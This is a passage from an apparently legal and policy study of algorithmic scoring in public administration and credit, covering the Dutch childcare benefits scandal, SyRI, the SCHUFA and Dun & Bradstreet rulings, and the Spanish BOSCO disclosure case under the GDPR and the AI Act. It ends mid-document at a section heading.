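From 2013 to 2019, officials at the Dutch tax authority, much like Ines's caseworker, checked by hand the benefits applications that a model had picked out, without knowing why it had picked them. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and in January 2021 the scandal brought down the Dutch government. Critics of opaque AI often cite the scandal, although the model was only one of several causes.

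### What went into the model and what the official saw

The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes and about a third for those on high ones. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, pays the money in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents sometimes have to pay some back. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. Paying before checking makes fraud easier. After a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, Toeslagen focused even more on finding fraud.

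A detailed account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority completed in July 2020 after inspecting Toeslagen's systems. The process ran as follows:

1. Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk.
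2. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to each of a few dozen indicators. These included the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
3. Toeslagen ran each month's applications through the scorecard, which gave every application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores and checked them by hand.

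The official could read the application and contact the parent, but could not see which indicators had raised the score. The tax authority confirmed this in writing. Meanwhile, Toeslagen could withhold the payment and often asked the parent for documents. If the official was satisfied, the family received its money, including arrears. Many families fared worse. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

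Amnesty International calls the model a black box, and it was one for the officials, mainly because nobody showed them the scorecard. Disclosure can remedy that. A person can follow a scorecard with a few dozen entries line by line, which makes it close to the kind of model that Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. With the scorecard beside the file, an official could in principle have worked out which answers had raised the score. The data protection authority obtained eight of these scorecards, so readable copies existed.

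On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer to the citizenship question was worth 8 points and the other minus 1. Toeslagen's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk score, though never enough by itself to produce a high one. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepted that Toeslagen needed to know an applicant's nationality, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence. But the indicator did not test for lawful residence. A Spanish nurse registered in Utrecht could have the same right to childcare benefit as her Dutch neighbour, yet her nationality would raise her risk score. The authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

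### Harm from the model, the law and the officials

The model affected who got checked. What a mistake then cost the family depended mostly on rules that had nothing to do with AI.

Suppose a parent received €14,000 in a year and paid €200 too little of her own contribution to the childcare costs. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority could reclaim the whole €14,000 and stop all future payments. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, any debt above €3,000 automatically counted as deliberate intent or gross negligence, and she could not repay it in instalments. Poorer parents often owed more because they had received more, and some families lost their homes.

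Officials added to the harm without needing a model. They refused to explain decisions, and the tax authority expected its fraud work to recover enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct. Officials also chose to run ordinary database queries to search for suspects by nationality. After one alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, Toeslagen retrieved data on all of the roughly 6,000 Ghanaian applicants.

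The model appears to have selected only a minority of the victims. Toeslagen used it from April 2013 to November 2019, according to a government letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. At 100 applications a month, officials would have checked about 8,000 in that time. More than 69,000 people later registered as possible victims. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough, because Toeslagen also described a different cut-off (everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that) and the government did not recognise everyone who registered as a victim.

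The model still put non-citizens at greater risk, because it made them more likely to be checked and a check was dangerous under those rules. It may also have reinforced earlier suspicion. The finance minister said Toeslagen had included the citizenship indicator because of what its past checks had found. If officials checked non-citizens more closely in those years, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned to select more non-citizens for checks.

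In November 2021 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the minister €2.75 million. According to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the fine covered the citizenship indicator, the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud, and the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which Toeslagen did not need. The minister accepted the findings.

Compensation has cost far more. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed every registration, more than 69,000 in all. Every parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average after assessment was €40,400. Parents can also claim further damages, which have averaged €72,937 through one route and about €26,000 through another, though the two routes serve different groups of parents. A refund of the reclaimed benefit would have done little for a family that had lost its home years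 earlier. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's progress report on the compensation programme, also lists recognising the injustice and helping families to move on among the programme's aims.

### SyRI, the model a court could not check

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a different tool, searched for fraud across the files of several public bodies at once. Municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and others could ask the social affairs minister to run a project, typically on a particular neighbourhood. A processing body linked their files under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then reviewed the hits, removed false ones and issued a "risk report" on each remaining person, marking them as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years without the person knowing.

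Civil society groups, two writers and a trade union sued the state and won in February 2020. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), was based largely on the state's secrecy. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, its indicators and the data used in any given project, arguing that people who knew the indicators would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

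Because of the secrecy, the court could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants described a system that used deep learning to profile whole neighbourhoods. The state described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, such as two people who claim benefits at different addresses but live together. It said that each indicator carried points, with more for rarer indicators, and that only totals above a threshold led to a hit. The court could not check this account, or the state's assurance that the inspectorate had validated the model. Based on what ministers had told parliament, it assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it.

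Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A state may interfere with it for a legitimate aim, such as the country's economic wellbeing, if the interference is necessary and strikes a fair balance. The Hague District Court agreed with the state that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. The court found that fraud was a serious problem and that the need to fight it was pressing enough to justify some intrusion.

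The state lost when the court weighed SyRI's purpose against its intrusion on privacy. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to think of any personal data that would fall outside them. Because the model was secret, a person flagged in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and the court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider this necessarily disproportionate, but it saw a risk that applying risk profiles to so much data would inadvertently link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The secrecy also made it harder to judge whether a project needed all the data it used, and no independent body checked this beforehand.

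The state pointed to the analysts who checked for false hits. The court found this human check insufficient because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret, and the people concerned learned nothing about it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the analysts reviewed the hits well.

The judgment gives limited support to the demand that authorities publish documentation. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to compensate for it. The legislation provided neither insight nor such safeguards, and the ruling does not rule out a system in which an independent body examines a secret model before each project.

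The court's concern about discrimination was well founded. Five months later, the data protection authority found that the childcare model had treated non-citizens as a greater risk.

### Would the AI Act have covered these systems?

The childcare model learned from examples, so it would count as an AI system. Toeslagen used it to decide whose entitlement to check, which fits Annex III, point 5(a), the entry on essential benefits. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that entry includes systems that only flag applications for possible fraud.

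Childcare benefit seems "essential" for a parent who has 96% of the cost refunded and could not go to work without it, although well-off parents receive it too and Recital 58 mentions social security benefits and housing assistance but not childcare. Even if childcare benefit were not essential, the model would still have counted as high-risk, because Toeslagen also used it for housing benefit, which the Commission counts as essential.

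The Act's exceptions for fraud detection concern finance. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Recital 58 similarly exempts systems for detecting fraud in financial services if EU law provides for them. Point 5(a) has no such exception, so a benefits agency cannot avoid Article 14 by calling its model a fraud detector. Toeslagen avoided that label and said its model looked for incorrect applications, which is even closer to evaluating eligibility.

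Under Recital 59, AI systems intended for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems, which Annex III lists separately under point 6. This exclusion does not affect point 5(a), so it would not matter that a tax authority paid the childcare benefit.

A model that selects income tax returns for audit normally falls outside the high-risk category, because it does not decide anyone's benefits and, under recital 59, is not a law enforcement system when the tax authority uses it for administrative work. Yet a wrong tax demand can hurt a family as much as a wrong benefit reclaim. The Dutch tax authority had other risk models besides the one at Toeslagen, including RAM. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025), the government concluded that the use of RAM had broken the privacy and security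 rules of the time. Under the AI Act, a tool of this sort could be high-risk, and so subject to Article 14, when it checks benefits but not when it checks taxes.

SyRI is harder to classify. If people wrote all the rules for its indicators, points and threshold by hand, it may not have been an AI system, and Article 14 would not have applied. If software derived them from data, SyRI probably would have been one. Deciding whether the Act applied could therefore have required the documents that the state refused to show the court.

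If SyRI was an AI system, its use against benefit fraud would probably fall under point 5(a) on the Commission's reading, but its searches for tax fraud and breaches of labour law would not. The exemption for preparatory tasks could not have covered SyRI or the childcare model, because both profiled people. The parties to the SyRI case agreed that SyRI did so, and the data protection authority found that the childcare model did too.

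### The childcare officials and Article 14(4)

The officials at Toeslagen clearly lacked the third of the five abilities in Article 14(4), interpreting the output. They knew that a file had scored high but not why. Even the thin reading of "interpret" requires officials to know what a score means and how often it is wrong, and they could not learn either from the fact that an application was among the month's 100 riskiest.

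Officials could not understand the model's limitations either, since they did not know what it took into account. An official might have noticed many foreign names in the files, but could not have known that citizenship carried points or compared those files with the ones the model had let through. Toeslagen did monitor the model's predictions. When it retrained the model in 2018, it removed the citizenship indicator because the indicator no longer helped to predict errors. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the indicator was gone by October 2018, nearly two years before the authority's finding of discrimination.

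Automation bias is harder to establish afterwards. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) report in *Reclaiming transparency* that officials justified decisions to parents with "because the algorithm said so". If they did, they had little other justification to give, because a system that selects a case without giving reasons raises suspicion and gives the official nothing to test.

The officials did have the fourth ability, at least formally, because they could find an application correct and release the payment whatever its score. But the payment might already be late by then, and the strict rules made this power less useful. An official who found a missing signature had legal grounds to reclaim everything, even if the model had selected the family for a bad reason.

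An official could not stop the system by clearing individual files, because the model would still deliver the next hundred a month later. Only the authority as a whole could decide to switch it off.

If Article 14 had applied, Toeslagen would have had to change what its officials could see. It could easily have shown them the scorecard, but that would not have changed the reclaim rules, and an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen: higher risk" might have taken it as a reason for suspicion.

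### What published documents could have revealed, and when

The model's documentation became public two years after Toeslagen stopped using the model. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021), a page on the Dutch government's website, includes a 75-page data protection impact assessment and a 30-page description of the selection process from March 2014.

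| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | Toeslagen starts to use the model |
| March 2014 | Date of the description of the selection process |
| March 2016 | Earliest documented scorecard with the citizenship indicator |
| July 2017 | The tax authority denies that it selects applicants for checks by nationality |
| October 2018 | The citizenship indicator is gone from the scorecard |
| April 2019 | Toeslagen's director corrects the 2017 denial |
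| November 2019 | Toeslagen stops using the model |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority reports its findings |
| November 2021 | The government publishes the documentation |

Anyone who read the March 2016 scorecard could have seen that citizenship affected the risk score. The public did not learn this until July 2020, and then only because someone had tipped off the data protection authority in April 2017. The tax authority itself said it had used the indicator since 2013.

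The 2017 denial illustrates why the document itself is more useful than an official's description of it. The tax authority also assured the National Ombudsman that a *second* nationality was not a reason for selection. This was true, but the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the material, from communication, in which the holder of a secret decides how to describe it. They criticised the original AI Act proposal for relying too much on communication, with no outside check on whether the explanations were accurate.

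Early publication would also have preserved evidence that a request for access in 2021 could not recover. Toeslagen kept no records of how it had trained the model before March 2016, and it can no longer retrieve the 2014 indicator scores from its archive. An employee deleted the nationality queries, citing data protection rules.

A scorecard alone would not have shown whom the model affected, because Toeslagen skipped some high-scoring applications, such as those it had checked recently. Readers would also have needed figures on the people whose files officials opened and on what happened to them. Technical documentation that covers only the model's design would not include these figures.

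Amnesty International argues that greater transparency could have exposed the harm earlier. This is convincing for the use of nationality, but less so for the ruinous repayment demands, which others had already criticised in public. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and in 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. Those responsible still took years to acknowledge how serious the problem was.

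The Netherlands now has a public algorithm register, but the dispute has shifted to whether agencies should profile people for fraud at all. In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

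## Credit scores in Germany and Austria: explanations for the person affected

Like the Dutch parents, who could not find out why an official had opened their file, a consumer in Germany and another in Austria learned little when they asked credit agencies for an explanation. Their cases reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as including a right to an explanation. That right belongs to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to equip the person overseeing the system.

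### How a score decides a loan that a clerk signs

SCHUFA is a private German company that gives banks and other businesses scores for consumers' creditworthiness. A score is the estimated probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it on the assumption that people behave like others who share their characteristics. If SCHUFA placed an applicant in a group of 10,000 people with similar records, of whom 9,100 had repaid, her score would be about 91%, however carefully she handles money.

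Suppose her bank requires a score of at least 93%. A clerk reads the application, sees that her score is lower and signs the refusal. The clerk may be free to lend anyway, but doesn't know what lowered the score. The clerk also has an incentive to refuse, because a manager will notice a bad loan but not a good customer who was turned away.

The applicant now has two companies to ask for an explanation. The bank made the decision without having the model, and SCHUFA, which has the model, can say that it never decided anything.

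### SCHUFA: producing the score can be the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

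The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU had never interpreted the article before.

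If the bank's refusal was the decision, a human had made it, and Article 22 arguably did not apply. If SCHUFA's calculation was the decision, no human had taken part. In the judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court took the second view for cases in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It went through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
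2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and everyone agreed that this was profiling.
3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The clerk is therefore relevant only to the third condition, because the way she and her colleagues behave shows how much the score matters. Her signature does not make the score any less automated.

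The Court also reasoned that if the score were treated only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ would struggle to get the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to disclose the logic because it would have made no automated decision, and the bank generally does not have it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The judges did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with an insufficient score, the test looks easy to meet, but at 600 it is much less clear. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because clerks who examine each file carefully might still agree with a good model nearly every time. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, a lawyers' commentary, argues that Article 22 does not apply if a person at the bank really decides,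 but that this person must reflect and deliberate, not merely pretend to. To assess this, a court would need evidence such as the reasons clerks record when they depart from the score.

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Paragraph 31 of the German data protection act was a valid legal exception, so the ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the paragraph regulates the use of scores and not their production. If Paragraph 31 is not a valid exception and no other exception applies, SCHUFA breaches Article 22 even if no consumer objects, because the prohibition applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

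The reasoning may apply beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner sees consequences for AI systems that prepare decisions in other fields. If caseworkers at Ines's benefits agency suspend payment in almost every case above 80, a court could treat the score of 87 as the decision, despite the caseworker's click. The analogy is imperfect because the CJEU considered a score that one company sells to another, whereas the agency runs the model itself. But the agency bought that model and may understand it no better than a bank understands SCHUFA's. The agency could still defend itself by pointing to a law that authorises automated decisions and protects claimants.

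### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a refusal over €10 a month

The second case shows that a right to information may yield little in practice. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency went to court and invoked trade secrecy.

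The Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, finding that the agency had told her too little, or at least had not properly justified withholding more. The agency had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at her score. The agency provided nothing more after the ruling. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city replied that the agency had already done enough.

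She sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had given her showed her creditworthiness as very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

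In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as a genuine right to an explanation. The Court derived the content of this right from its purpose: people need to know the reasons for a decision to properly exercise their rights under Article 22 to contest it and put forward their own view.

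The explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. A company also cannot claim that its model is too complicated to explain.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In another invented case, a phone company requires 60 points. An applicant gets 30 for her payment record, 12 for her age, 8 for her district and 6 for having lived at her address for less than two years, which makes 56. After two years there, she would get 12 points for her address instead of 6, for a total of 62. She doesn't need the formula to understand that she was refused because she moved recently,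 or to object that the company has the wrong moving date.

Another advantage of this kind of explanation is that it works for a black box. The company can change one input and run the model again, even if nobody can follow the calculation. But the company also has some choice over which factors to emphasise. Four more points for a different district would have brought the same applicant to exactly 60. A letter that mentioned only her move would be true, but would leave out a factor she might consider much less fair. The company's duty to make clear which data it used should prevent it from concealing the district altogether.

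The CJEU said that if the agency had withheld the profile behind the refusal, CK could demand it through her ordinary right of access to her data. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her. But the judges did not endorse the expert's whole list as a minimum for everyone.

### Who weighs the trade secret

Some items on that list could reveal other people's data or the agency's business secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information protected must hand it to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It should look for ways to share the information without harming others' rights, and the person should still receive some information.

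Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, where it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot decide the balance between access and secrecy in advance.

If the agency claims that all its weights are secret, a judge could examine them together with a sample of other people's scores, confirm that the explanation matches the calculation, and release only the factors that decided the result. CK would then have to trust the judge's check, which is still better than trusting the agency's word. But the procedure is slow. More than five years after her first victory, the CJEU was still explaining what the agency had to tell her, and an applicant who needs a phone this month will not wait that long.

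### Article 86: an explanation when a human decides

The GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover decisions that a human really makes using an AI system's output. Article 86 of the AI Act covers these decisions and gives the affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The person must ask the deployer, and the system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III. As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, emphasises that the person makes this last assessment themselves, and that the article covers both fully and partly automated decisions. Ines would easily qualify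 on these points, since she lost her income and then her flat.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which concerns critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. EU law, or national law that complies with it, can also restrict the right for particular uses. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation would normally rely on the GDPR. The right also does not apply if the system falls under the exemption in Article 6(3).

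Article 86 may also deliver less. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection and AI, interprets it as requiring a deployer to explain only the AI's role and the contents of the decision, not the logic. Ines's agency could then write that a model had rated her likely to be ineligible and that a caseworker had then suspended her payment, which would be accurate but nearly useless to her. The word "meaningful" supports asking for more, but the agency can only pass on what it knows, and the provider's instructions may not explain why an individual scored 87.

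Article 86 has another weakness in credit scoring because it covers decisions "taken by the deployer". If SCHUFA runs its own model and sends the bank a number, SCHUFA looks like the deployer, but the bank takes the decision. Each could again refer the applicant to the other. A court could close this gap by treating the score as a decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR, or by regarding the bank as a user of the system too, but neither outcome is certain.

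### When Article 86 takes effect

The July 2026 amendment leaves open whether Article 86 was postponed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and warns against assuming a blanket extension. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that provisions not yet in force and not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Read literally, that includes Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

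But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. If no such system legally counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, nobody can use Article 86 before then. The literal reading fits the Act's structure better, but this second reading avoids a right that refers to a category not yet in operation.

The grace period for older systems also covers deployers, which reduces the practical difference between the readings. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, its cut-off has moved with the new deadline. If so, an unchanged scoring model from 2026 is exempt whichever reading is right, and the consumer may have to wait for a new model even after December 2027. Ines might have to wait until the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

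The courts have not answered this question. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian dispute in which a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of its fees, and the Sofia court referred 17 questions to the CJEU in November 2024, long before the article could apply. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) examines this reference and one other and concludes that neither could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

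### A right of the person and a design duty

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act give humans different roles in handling automated output. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a "gate", a human without whom no decision can come about, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system. A bank whose clerk carefully decides every application falls outside Article 22, but could still fail Article 14 if the provider never designed the system for proper oversight.

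| | GDPR, Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Controller, the body that determines why and how to process the personal data | Deployer | Provider |
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Decision with such effects, based on the output of an Annex III system, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Supply of a high-risk system, before any decision |
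| Content | Prohibition with exceptions; human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest; explanation of the procedure and principles applied | Explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Design that allows effective oversight |
| Remedy for the person | Complaint to the data protection authority, court action, compensation | Request to the deployer, complaint to the market surveillance authority | Complaint to the market surveillance authority; no individual claim in the article itself |

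In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and could deactivate them permanently if their ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were blocked. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed.

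The case offers less guidance on meaningful review than its size suggests. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority did not have to determine how much a reviewer must do. A case in which an employee clicked "confirm" every ten seconds would have been harder to decide and more instructive for Ines.

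Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate digital omnibus on data, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks could then more easily fully automate loan refusals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

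Governments seem reluctant to accept the change to the structure of Article 22. On 20 February 2026, the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the change appeared to have been dropped from the Council's draft. That draft is a negotiating position and does not bind the European Parliament. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the AI and data proposals had "diverged sharply" by June 2026, with negotiators having reached a deal on AI in May.

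### What one person's explanation can reveal

An individual explanation is most useful when a score is based on a factual error. If Ines learns that her score rose because of a second income, she can show that the payment was a refund. CK can demand to know why two assessments of her finances are incompatible if she sees them both. A company that must write such explanations also has a reason to find out how its model produces its results before it refuses anyone.

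An explanation can expose discrimination if the model uses the suspect factor directly. A Spanish nurse in Utrecht would have learned from an accurate explanation of the Dutch childcare benefits model that not being Dutch raised her risk score. But a model can also disadvantage foreigners without using nationality, for instance by using the districts where many of them live. The explanation would then mention her postcode, and she could not tell whether Dutch applicants with otherwise similar files got lower risk scores.

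Error rates are even harder to see from one case. In the invented city, the agency could send each of the 2,450 wrongly flagged households an accurate explanation of its own flag, and none would learn that about four in five flags are wrong. Each household would know only that the model was wrong about them, and the agency could dismiss that as an exception.

People can draw attention to a practice by pooling what they know. The Uber investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, collected by a human rights association. But people who complain are not a random sample, so even a perfect explanation for each of the 171 would not have shown how often the software was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some drivers than others. That requires data on the drivers who never complained, including those the software took no action against.

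## Requests for code and documents: Spain's BOSCO and the EU's iBorderCtrl

Outsiders need documents about a program to find out how often it wrongly refuses people. If the authority does not publish them, someone has to request them. Two such requests were made seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2018. Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer and Pirate Party politician, asked for the files of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on detecting lies at borders. Civio won after seven years, while Breyer won a small part of what he wanted after three years and lost his appeal for the rest.

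### How BOSCO refuses an applicant

According to the *Preguntas frecuentes* (FAQ) page of MITECO, the Spanish energy ministry, the discount is normally 35% of the regulated electricity price, or 50% for severely vulnerable customers. The 35% rate has been raised to 42.5% until the end of 2026. Most applicants have to show that their household income is below a limit, which is higher for groups such as single parents and people with disabilities. Large families and pensioners on the minimum retirement or disability pension qualify whatever their income.

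The Spanish Supreme Court judgment that ended Civio's case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), describes what happens when a customer applies to her electricity company. The company enters the household's details into BOSCO, which the ministry runs. BOSCO checks whether the household meets the requirements and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. The company does not see the income data behind the flag. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also prevents the company from telling her why it has refused her.

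Unlike Ines's caseworker, the electricity company has no second button, so a wrong red flag stands unless the customer complains to the consumer authorities. She has to do so without knowing which requirement she supposedly failed. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, the article at issue in the SCHUFA case. The government's lawyers still called the program a mere tool after that.

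The Civio foundation's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million people were receiving the discount, out of 5.5 million who could have. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the shortfall on the complicated procedure, malfunctioning software and the lack of information about refusals. *Spain*, an article by the Berlin-based non-profit AlgorithmWatch, gave a figure of half a million people who were refused although they might be eligible.

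Neither figure measures BOSCO's errors. All existing recipients of the discount had to register again by the end of 2018 under tighter rules, and many eligible people may never have applied. Some of the half million were presumably not entitled to the discount.

Civio also identified two specific faults. BOSCO refused widows who were entitled to the discount, and it required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not require. A widow's pension is not among the pensions that qualify automatically, but a widow can still qualify if her income is low. The first fault could have arisen if the program checked only the type of pension and not her income.

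### What the ministry released and what it withheld

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests of the program against that specification, the source code in use, and anything else that would help explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which under Spanish law amounted to a refusal, and in November Civio complained to the national transparency council.

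There the ministry did argue that a program is not "public information", that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, that others could copy the software, and that it could not release parts separately. The council rejected most of these arguments on 18 February 2019. It found that the ministry had invoked security without explaining how a general description of the program could threaten it. The council ordered the ministry to release the specification and the test results within ten working days, but let it withhold the source code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property.

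Civio received two documents. A "functional analysis" explained what BOSCO does and how, and a list of test cases described applicants' possible situations and how the program would respond to each.

A reader who knows the law can compare it with the functional analysis and find a rule that the ministry misunderstood, but she cannot tell whether the code follows the analysis. Suppose the law grants a discount to people who earn at most €12,000, and the analysis repeats this correctly, but a programmer types "less than" instead of "at most". The program would refuse everyone who earns exactly €12,000. Unless a test case uses that figure, the mistake is visible only in the code or in the refusals.

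A Madrid court nevertheless decided on 30 December 2021 that the two documents were enough. It found that they showed how BOSCO worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio's claims about errors had no basis. The court reasoned that anyone refused could still appeal and prove that she met the requirements, but it did not say how she would come to suspect an error in the program. It also rejected Civio's fallback request for only the lines of code that make the decision, because the request came too late in the proceedings.

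The Audiencia Nacional, the national court that heard the appeal, agreed on 30 April 2024. It relied on a ministry IT official's warning that attackers could search the code for undiscovered weaknesses. They might then access tax records or data on disability and gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

By then the transparency council had changed its position. A 2025 report from Madrid's city council (Ayuntamiento de Madrid) traces the transparency council's decisions back to 2016, when it upheld two complaints in one of the first Spanish rulings on public access to algorithms. Its 2024 decisions again favoured access, and it withdrew from the BOSCO case instead of defending its own refusal. The Supreme Court admitted the appeal in November 2024 to decide whether the ministry should release the code, according to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms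 at stake* (2025). The judges held a hearing on 8 July 2025 and ruled on 11 September. The Madrid report mistakenly gives the hearing date as the date of the judgment.

### Why the Supreme Court ordered disclosure

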